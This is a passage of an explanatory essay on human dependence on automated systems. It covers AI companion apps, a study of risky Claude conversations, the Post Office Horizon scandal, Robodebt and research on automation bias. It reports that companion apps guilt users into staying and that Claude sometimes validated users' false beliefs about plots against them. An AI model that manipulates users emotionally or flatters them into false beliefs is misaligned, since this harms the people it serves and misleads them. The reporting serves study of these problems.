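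A company can use such a bond to keep a customer talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the app responded with an emotional appeal, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, these appeals increased people's activity after saying goodbye by as much as 14 times. People who receive an ordinary goodbye write very little afterwards, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds.

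The people who stayed did so out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The appeals also made them feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. So people can notice this kind of pressure, resent it and still respond to it. But participants in an experiment have no long relationship with the chatbot. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year might take the same appeal as affection.

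Attached users get angry with companies when they lose something they value. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companions had turned cold, and some described their feelings as grief. The company restored the feature to existing users the following month. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model whose warm manner many people liked, with GPT-5. Some users said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI made the old model available again to paying subscribers, but withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

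These protests count against the idea that attachment makes people excuse whatever a company does. But the users were demanding the return of a product, not fairer treatment, and the two aims can conflict. A user who fears losing her companion may accept a higher price or looser privacy terms to keep it. She may also blame the company for a price rise but excuse the companion for making her feel guilty when she says goodbye, because she loves it. This last suggestion is a guess, which researchers could test by telling attached and unattached users about the same manipulation and comparing whom they blame.

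### Conversations that users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users can be satisfied with conversations that put them at risk, though companies often cite user satisfaction as evidence that a product treats people well. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, replace her moral judgements with the AI's, or lead her to hand over personal decisions in ways that don't reflect her values.

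They used Claude models to rate the conversations instead of reading them themselves. One model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest as showing no risk or a mild, moderate or severe one. The more capable model also summarized groups of similar conversations in a way that hid users' identities. On a set that people had also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a conversation that a person rated "mild" could get any rating except "severe" and still count as a match.

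Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

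In the worst cases, Claude told users they were right about elaborate plots against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Other users asked it what to write to a romantic interest, sent the message it wrote and came back for the next one, sometimes over 50 to 100 exchanges. Most often, users asked for the validation or instructions. The model agreed too readily with what people already believed more often than it invented facts.

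Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. These conversations also became more common over the year. The researchers could not say why, because users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

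A thumbs up shows that a user who chose to give a rating liked the conversation at that moment. It doesn't show that she would have disliked a more challenging answer, because she never saw one, or what she will think after acting on the advice. A woman who asks for a draft message to her former partner can rate the wording straight away, but she won't know whether sending it was wise until he replies.

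The researchers did find some later regret. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about the same size, users had adopted false beliefs and often acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most still held the beliefs. Conversations with signs that someone had adopted a false belief got above-average ratings, which is worrying because it suggests that people rate a harmful conversation badly only after they recognise the harm. Conversations with signs of a regretted action or moral judgement got much lower ratings, but this is unsurprising because the researchers often identified such cases by the regret itself.

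These figures can't show how common regret is. The researchers could detect regret only if a user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it, and they could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who regretted a message but never opened the chat again would count as having no regret.

In roughly a quarter of conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's support from family, friends or professionals had collapsed, and some users were distressed by limits on how many messages they could send. Signs of actual harm were more common when users were more attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. This doesn't prove that attachment caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may be more likely both to become attached and to act on bad advice.

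None of this shows that Anthropic exploited anyone, because a company may gain nothing when its AI flatters a user into a bad decision. But the ratings do create a temptation, because AI companies use human preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that take over a user's judgement, and used the program to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Selecting answers this way barely changed how often they took over the user's judgement. Training a model to score well on that program would therefore have neither fixed the problem on those prompts nor made it much worse.

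### Whether people are ceasing to care

In the United States, concern about AI has not fallen as more people have used it, which suggests that dependence is not making people indifferent. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans if the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it stayed at about half through 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34%. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer.

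Use has kept growing while concern rose and then levelled off. This suggests resignation more than indifference, but only weakly. About half of Americans were worried and about a third had used ChatGPT, so the worried people and the users could be largely different groups. Even people in both groups may not be resigned. They may worry about AI's effect on jobs or elections but be happy with what it does for them. Others use AI at work because their employer expects it.

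Pew has also found that more than half of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. Those answers resemble the two statements in Turow's test, but the people who gave both could be only a few per cent of the total, so we can't tell how many were resigned. Researchers could get better evidence by asking the same people every year how much they use AI, what worries them and whether they think they could refuse it.

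Even strong concern may have little political effect if people care more about other things. The 79% who told Turow and colleagues that regulation was urgent were judging the issue by itself. Voters with a list of priorities have to weigh it against things like prices and health care, and only 2% called regulating technology companies a top priority in a Morning Consult poll taken after the 2024 American presidential election. Liberties' *Democracy Dies in the Techno-Dump*, a critical essay, treats that result as a sign that Americans hardly care. But a person can sincerely want a law against hidden commissions and never change her vote over it, and the companies that would oppose the law can count on that.

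People have organised against automated systems, and sometimes won. In August 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm helped to set pupils' final grades in England and lowered nearly 40% of the grades their teachers had recommended. Pupils protested in the streets, and the government abandoned the algorithm's results within days. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for almost five months, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Some large American cities have banned their police from using facial recognition, but only 30% of people in Turow's 2022 survey knew this. People who haven't heard of these successes have less reason to think refusing can work.

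The pupils all received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' recommendations. The screenwriters already had a union, and the studios needed their work. The shopper has neither advantage, since her losses are small, scattered over years and different from everyone else's. Both protests are also famous partly because they succeeded, so they don't show how often people in her position try to organise and fail.

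In November 2020, Californians approved Proposition 24, which gave them more control over what companies do with their personal data. But on the same ballot they approved Proposition 22, which let ride-hailing and delivery companies keep treating their drivers as contractors instead of employees. The companies spent around $200 million campaigning for it, and many of the voters were their customers.

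## The Post Office Horizon scandal: the steps in one case

The English pupils who protested against their exam grades won within days, but it took the people who ran Britain's local post offices more than 20 years. Accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches, and around 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd in *Post Office scandal*, a Press Association report from October 2026.

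The record of what people knew and when is unusually full. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, held 226 days of hearings and took oral evidence from 298 witnesses. The case only partly fits the worry about dependence on machines, because the people who lost money noticed at once, while the Post Office, which relied on the software, refused to accept the problem.

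### How Horizon created debts

A subpostmaster is a self-employed person who runs a post office branch under contract, often inside a shop they own. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon computer system in its branches. Staff entered every stamp sale, pension payment and cash deposit at a terminal, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period the subpostmaster counted the actual cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

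One fault came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland. The subpostmistress moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet that she also served. The screen froze, she pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. She could see the mistake because she knew how much cash she had carried. Someone who finds an unexplained gap at the end of a month, after thousands of transactions, has much less information for tracing the cause.

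The standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated this as covering any shortfall they couldn't explain. At the terminal they could pay the money in or accept the shortfall as a debt, but to dispute it they had to phone a helpline. They couldn't start a new accounting period until they had declared that the accounts balanced. Some who could neither find the money nor explain the gap signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next morning, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

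In England and Wales any organisation may bring a private prosecution, and the Post Office brought most of these cases itself. It investigated the alleged crime, claimed to be the victim and decided whether to charge. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, puts the reported convictions based on Horizon evidence at more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, or over 50 a year. In the previous 11 years there were 90, about eight a year, and most of those came after Horizon came into use in 1996. The two counts may not be equally complete, but the difference is large enough that the Post Office should have asked why so many of its subpostmasters appeared to be committing crimes.

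### Two decades of reports

Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales, reported trouble within weeks of getting Horizon in 2000. The system showed a shortfall of about £6,000, most of which he traced to duplicate entries. He refused to accept liability for losses he could not investigate, and in 2003 the Post Office ended his contract. In a separate dispute over a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, an independent expert studied the helpline records and concluded that many of the calls were about real faults. The Post Office settled that case on confidential terms.

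Other subpostmasters fared worse. Lee Castleton, of Bridlington in Yorkshire, phoned the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer and lost in 2007. The judge also ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt. Jo Hamilton, in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and in return the Post Office dropped a charge of theft.

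In 2009 a computing magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Bates and others formed a campaign group. The following year Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury that Horizon was to blame for about £74,000 missing from her accounts. Shortly before her trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that had caused errors in the accounts of about 60 branches. It affected a newer version of Horizon than hers, but it was plainly relevant to whether the software could go wrong, and nobody told her defence. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

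Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office then hired the forensic accounting firm Second Sight, which reported in 2013 that two bugs had affected 76 branches. That July Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its main expert witness had known of bugs and failed to mention them in court. The prosecutions dwindled and had ended by 2015, but the people already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until their appeals in 2020.

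According to the Post Office's *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*, 555 subpostmasters brought a civil claim for damages over terminated contracts and prosecutions. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled largely in their favour on what the contract required. In his second main ruling, the High Court's *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), issued on 16 December, he found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. He compared the Post Office's insistence that the software was sound to maintaining that the earth is flat.

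In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, calling the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". By the end of 2023 courts had still overturned fewer than 100 of the convictions. In the first week of January 2024 ITV broadcast a four-part television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. Within ten days of the first episode the prime minister promised a law to quash the rest. The law came into force on 24 May.

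In July 2025 the inquiry published the first volume of its report, which deals mainly with the harm to victims and with compensation. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* summarises its finding that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and at least 59 had contemplated it. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, on the crowdfunded blog Post Scandal, reported that the rest of the report could not appear before September 2026, and that police were waiting for it before recommending charges.

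By 30 September 2026, the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Far more people received compensation than were prosecuted, because many had covered false shortfalls with their own money without going to court.

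### The presumption that computers work

English law favoured Horizon's figures in court. A supporter of reform described the older rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected its output. Parliament followed the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that recommends changes to the law, and repealed section 69 in 1999, the year Horizon's national rollout began.

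Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary" (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Subpostmasters did not formally have to prove their innocence, but Horizon's figure was often the main evidence that any money had gone missing, and Fujitsu held the records that would contain any evidence that the system was faulty. Misra's lawyers asked for more of this data several times and did not get all they wanted. A parliamentary supporter of reform argued in the magazine Computer Weekly that the presumption puts the burden on those least able to produce the evidence.

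The old rule might not have saved them. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly, and did not require an expert. A Post Office witness could have given similar assurances about Horizon. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, not on the presumption, and said that a new presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court.

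Both explanations can be true, because the presumption made concealment more effective. If the Post Office had had to prove that Horizon was working at a particular branch, staying silent about bugs would have weakened its own case. Because courts presumed that Horizon was working, the silence instead deprived defendants of evidence they needed to show otherwise. A duty to prove reliability would also have given an honest prosecutor a reason to ask Fujitsu for the records before charging anyone.

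Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption and required court rules giving people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. The government preferred to change the court rules and keep the presumption. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system".

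The strongest reason for keeping some presumption that computers work properly is that almost every modern trial includes messages, phone records or other computer output. The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. That day the committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with interested peers. The amendments concern the laws on business records and on computer output that depends on information a person entered. They may make it easier to challenge computer evidence, but they leave the presumption in place.

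### Who failed to check

Subpostmasters kept checking Horizon's figures, so automation complacency does not describe them. At the end of every accounting period they compared Horizon's figure with the cash in the drawer, which is how they found the shortfalls. Many then searched their receipts and phoned for help.

Fujitsu kept a detailed record of each branch's transactions, which Post Office investigators could request. But the contract limited how many requests the Post Office could make each year before paying extra, and in many prosecutions nobody obtained the record or examined it properly. Not requesting the data could save the Post Office a fee, while the subpostmaster bore the loss if Horizon was wrong. The Post Office therefore had too little reason to check, even if everyone in it was honest.

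Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though. Unlike the people in the flight simulators, the Post Office was warned week after week by subpostmasters reporting failures to its helpline. Investigators heard those reports and still trusted Horizon's figure over them, which resembles automation bias more than complacency.

Some of this deference was probably sincere. Subpostmasters do sometimes steal, and a thief might blame the computer. An investigator therefore had some reason to doubt the first subpostmaster who blamed it, but much less reason to doubt the hundredth. The Post Office also knew that branch accounts could be wrong, because its central staff regularly sent corrections when a branch's figures disagreed with those of a bank or another client.

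Apart from any excessive trust in Horizon, Post Office managers had reasons to avoid having it inspected. In 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager, wrote an internal report on the complaints about Horizon. He later told the inquiry that he had been asked to set out only the grounds for confidence in the system. In the report, he warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that a review might halt current prosecutions and could raise questions about past ones.

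Dependence did contribute here, but in a different way than in the laboratory. Horizon kept the accounts for the whole network, and hundreds of convictions depended on it. The more the Post Office relied on the software, the more it stood to lose by admitting a fault. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, six years after the High Court's ruling, having struggled to build a replacement.

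### No records of their own and no easy way out

The evidence best supports the claim that subpostmasters had no independent way to reconstruct their accounts. With paper ledgers, someone who was £500 short could go back through the entries and look for the mistake. Under Horizon, subpostmasters could see only the terminal's reports, which often didn't show whether a shortfall came from a typing error, theft by an assistant or a software fault. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. If that happened, the subpostmaster could not have explained the figures on the screen even by remembering every transaction that day.

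The subpostmasters had lost access to the evidence rather than their bookkeeping skills. Bates could still do accounts well enough to find duplicate entries, and experienced subpostmasters had not forgotten how to balance a till. More practice at bookkeeping would not have restored their access to the evidence. The accountants who had relied on their firm's software for years, by contrast, had lost the skills themselves.

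Leaving was also hard. The contract let subpostmasters resign with notice, but many had borrowed money to buy the shop, lived above it and relied on post office customers for their other sales. The Post Office could also still pursue the debt after they resigned. Bates refused to pay and lost his branch, so others could reasonably expect the same if they openly refused. These pressures help explain why people paid shortfalls they disputed or signed accounts they didn't believe, but not why anyone failed to notice.

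### Concealment, money and isolation

If Horizon had been equally faulty but the Post Office had disclosed every bug it knew about, many of the prosecutions would probably have collapsed. Concealment therefore explains how long the scandal lasted better than blind trust does, especially after Clarke's warning in 2013. It explains the early years less well, because many investigators then seem not to have looked for bugs and so had nothing to hide. The inquiry's later volumes will matter most for the question of what individual executives knew at each stage.

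Self-interest reinforced the concealment. The Post Office took millions of pounds from subpostmasters to cover supposed shortfalls, and Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) argues that the Post Office noted the profit without asking where the money came from. Freeths represented the 555 claimants, so it is hardly neutral, but the payments clearly went to the Post Office. Reputation probably mattered at least as much as the money, since banks and government departments also relied on the Post Office's accounts.

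The Post Office could also outspend its critics. The court ordered Castleton to pay legal costs of 12 times the sum in dispute. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the victims as an MP and a peer, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Parallel Parliament. The 555 claimants settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, but most of it went to lawyers and the investors who had funded the case, leaving the claimants an average of about £20,000 each. The Post Office's greater resources are enough to explain why individual shopkeepers lost and why most never sued, even without dependence on machines.

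Isolation kept the victims from finding one another. Many recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. Subpostmasters worked in thousands of separate branches, and those whose neighbours thought they had stolen pensioners' money were unlikely to talk about it. Only the Post Office could see all the complaints together. The case resembles Instacart's price tests, which came to light when strangers compared their screens. Members of the 2009 campaign group also compared their experiences, but they had to overcome shame and criminal records first.

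These rival explanations fit the persistence of the scandal better than any theory about people's attention, but the software also mattered. The Post Office had always had the power to prosecute, more money than any subpostmaster and a reputation to protect, yet it convicted far fewer people before Horizon. Horizon kept producing false shortfalls that looked like precise evidence, and the Post Office used its legal and financial power to turn them into debts and convictions.

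### Why the public took so long

For most of the period before January 2024, the public saw court verdicts against apparently dishonest shopkeepers, who took the blame much as Elish's "moral crumple zone" would predict. Anyone who believed the verdicts saw no wrong by Horizon to be angry about. So although the delay in public anger resembles the outrage deficit, for most of that time people were not judging a machine.

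The years after the 2019 judgment are a fairer test, because the truth was public by then. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the story, but anger stayed modest until ITV dramatised it. The drama added little that campaigners didn't already know, but it showed millions of viewers what the Post Office had done to particular people. Viewers directed much of their anger at executives, and more than a million people signed a petition for Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, to lose an honour. That fits the finding that people react to human motives. But complicated legal scandals without computers also go unnoticed for years, and there is no similar case with a human bookkeeper in place of Horizon, so it is unclear whether the machine delayed public anger.

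The argument over computer evidence has continued despite anger at the Horizon prosecutions. Lloyd reports that some branches used an earlier program, Capture, between 1992 and 2000, and that a 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found it was probably faulty too. In March 2026, Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, in which the convicted woman had died and her elderly husband was still waiting.

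### An error that became exploitation

Nobody seems to have designed Horizon to cheat subpostmasters. The duplicate entries at Dalmellington were an accident, and software faults could create surpluses as well as shortfalls. Ferguson's test depends on when the Post Office ought to have known that its gains wronged subpostmasters. By 2013 at the latest, after Second Sight's findings and Clarke's advice, it had ample reason to believe that it had wronged them by taking their money, but it kept the money and left the convictions standing. The Cleveleys expert had given it cause to investigate almost ten years earlier.

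The exploitation arguably began even earlier. Even if the Post Office had sincerely believed in Horizon, it demanded that people pay for losses they could not investigate, under a contract they could not easily leave. That takes advantage of a weak position whether or not the software is at fault. Employers and franchisors often make people answer for missing cash, which can be fair if the records are good, but not if the people who hold the records refuse to let the accused examine them. Horizon is therefore best described as a faulty machine that an institution exploited, first negligently and later knowingly.

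Australia's Robodebt scheme differs from Horizon because its software did what officials had asked. From 2015 the government compared welfare claimants' reported earnings with their annual tax records, and often assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits while out of work in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and so to owe money. Claimants then had to find payslips that could be years old or accept the debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging income did not comply with the law. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Claimants and journalists identified the averaging problem within months of the scheme's expansion in 2016,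 because they could check the method with a payslip and a calculator. It took far longer for anyone outside the Post Office to be able to demonstrate Horizon's bugs. But the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, when it was about to lose in court. It later agreed to repay more than A$700 million.

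## What restores attention and concern

The right remedy depends on which step has failed. Welfare claimants could check Robodebt's method themselves, but even a careful subpostmaster could not have seen what was happening inside Horizon. People who have stopped looking need a reason to look again, and people who have lost a skill need practice. If the evidence is on a company's server, someone else needs the power to obtain it.

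Most of the trials test ways to restore people's attention. In most trials, the machine makes mistakes that nobody gains by hiding.

### Taking back the controls

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tried to correct the inattention that earlier volunteers had shown in the flight simulator. Participants again steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, this time for three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had missed too many failures took over. A control group left the automation on throughout.

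All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a spell of manual control caught significantly more afterwards, and the spell added ten minutes' work in an hour and a half. Switching between manual and automatic control seems to do little harm in itself. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had people switch every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control.

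The 1996 experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after they had done the task manually, so it doesn't show how often a pilot or a programmer would need a manual period over a year. The version that identified poor monitors also relied on experimenters who knew when the machine had failed. Similarly, an employer can't identify the people who miss a hidden commission unless it already knows about the commission.

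The shopper could do the equivalent by choosing her next appliance without the assistant. She would relearn which features matter and see what rival products cost, which might well reveal the $40 mark-up. But she would not find out whether a shop was showing her a higher price than it showed her neighbour.

Training can also include machine failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some had the alarms fail to sound, while the others were only told that this could happen. Those who had experienced the failures checked the alarms more afterward and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the system's diagnoses any more carefully, and they followed wrong ones as often as the others did.

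People therefore learned to distrust only the part of the machine that had failed. This may help explain why Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although Skitka's training did make the machine's wrong instructions less persuasive. A trainer can only rehearse failures she has thought of, and an exploiter has good reason to choose others.

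### Planting cases to find

Throughout the year, airport X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, then immediately show the screener whether she caught it. One reason is that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a laboratory version of baggage screening in which the share of threats that people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

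Planted cases can raise the number of catches in two ways. They may make a screener better at telling a gun from a hairdryer, or they may only make her more willing to stop a bag when she is unsure, in which case she also stops more innocent passengers. Chen and Howe hoped for the first effect. They asked volunteers to search for targets that appeared in 4% of images, and compared two systems that took about the same amount of work. In one, two people examined every image. In the other, one person examined every image, plus extra images that always contained a target, which brought the share of images with targets to 44%.

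In the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two experiments, which used blurred discs in place of tumours, people caught more targets when extra ones were planted, but they also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with a target from images without one, and advised against a clinical trial. However, each experiment started with only 14 observers, and they cite studies of working baggage screeners and of cervical-cancer screening in which short bursts of frequent targets did improve this ability. The effect of a burst wore off within a few dozen images.

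Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile. If a false alarm means a minute's search and a miss means a bomb on an aircraft, a screener should stop more bags. The same applies to a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands, since reading a harmless command twice takes seconds. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the scores for other purposes.

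The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people had to report a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags. Reporting the bottle did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Reviewers who spend months catching commands that delete files may be no better at noticing a command that quietly copies a customer list.

Airports are unusual in having tested their screeners against people trying to hide something. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared four years of screeners' scores on planted images at a European airport with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those who did well on planted images tended to find more. A planted-image score one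 standard deviation above average corresponded to a detection rate of roughly 85% in the covert tests.

Planted cases can therefore identify who is good at catching deliberate concealment, but this doesn't show that planting them makes anyone better at it. Smuggled items were also harder to spot than planted images, so the scores overstated how well screeners detected them. Scores rose over the four years, possibly because screeners came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat.

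Feedback is a less promising part of the method. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity cards, found that telling them after each decision whether they were right did not stop them missing rare fakes. It mainly changed how readily they called a card a fake. According to the study, real checkpoints can't offer such feedback anyway, because nobody would need a human checker if the right answer were already known.

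### Making someone answer for the result

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), with students in a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who did not. In another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to tell friend from enemy using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

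It is doubtful whether telling people they will be held accountable works as well on professionals, who usually feel responsible already. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) proposed this remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, after trying it on two groups. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tried it on airline pilots, it made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

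Accountability also helps only people who have the means to find the fault. Subpostmasters had to answer for every penny that Horizon showed as missing, but Fujitsu held the records. Holding the Post Office accountable would have been more useful, since it could have requested the records and suffered nothing when it didn't. The shopper's position is a milder version of the subpostmasters', since she already bears the full loss from a bad recommendation.

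### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who work out their own answer first have something to compare with the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested this approach and two similar ones, which they called "cognitive forcing". They asked people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

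| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the best replacement, across all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing restored slightly less than half the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and did not significantly reduce the benefit of having the AI. But people who worked alone still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. When the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement, forcing no longer significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment is better evidence for making people pause and think than for having them decide first in particular.

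Research with current AI systems has concentrated on asking users questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used generative AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, and some did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the work feel harder. Doing both may have been counterproductive. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers would choose the less effective one.

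According to research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026), explanations can make people rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources help them reject wrong ones. Both can also make people less likely to ask a follow-up question. People rely less on an AI when checking is more worthwhile, according to the same summary, which fits the improvement Shaw and Nave found when they offered money and feedback.

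None of these systems was designed to persuade its users. In Sabour and colleagues' study, participants rated the options before talking to a manipulative assistant, which still often moved them towards a harmful purchase. The study had no comparison group that skipped the first rating, so rating first may have helped a little, but it was clearly not enough. A customer who tells an assistant her first choice also reveals what it has to talk her out of. She would do better to write the choice down privately, along with the most she is willing to pay.

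### Practice without the machine

If skills fade through disuse, regular unaided work should preserve them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers move people between doing it with and without AI. Both proposals are based on research into automation, but the paper does not test them.

Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still worked without AI on some days, and on those days they found fewer adenomas than before they started using AI. This evidence is indirect, but if AI caused the fall, switching it off part of the time is not enough. Deliberate practice could work better, for instance if a senior colleague reviewed recordings of the unaided examinations and told the doctors what they had missed.

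In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation off. The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Judging a machine's output depends on these kinds of mental skills, so practice should include diagnosing problems as well as handling the controls.

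Unaided practice may harm other people. If AI raised a clinic's detection rate from 25% to 30%, one unaided day in ten would lower its average by half a percentage point, and the patients examined that day would bear the loss. Practising on recorded cases avoids this problem. The shopper could do a similar exercise with little effort by comparing three washing machines on paper before asking the assistant about them.

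### Giving the checking to another machine

Software can check the fiftieth request as carefully as the first. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. The model caught more of the bugs that people had deliberately inserted than paid human reviewers did. It also reported problems that didn't exist, but people working with the model made fewer such false reports than it did alone. Anthropic similarly uses an automated check on its coding agent's commands.

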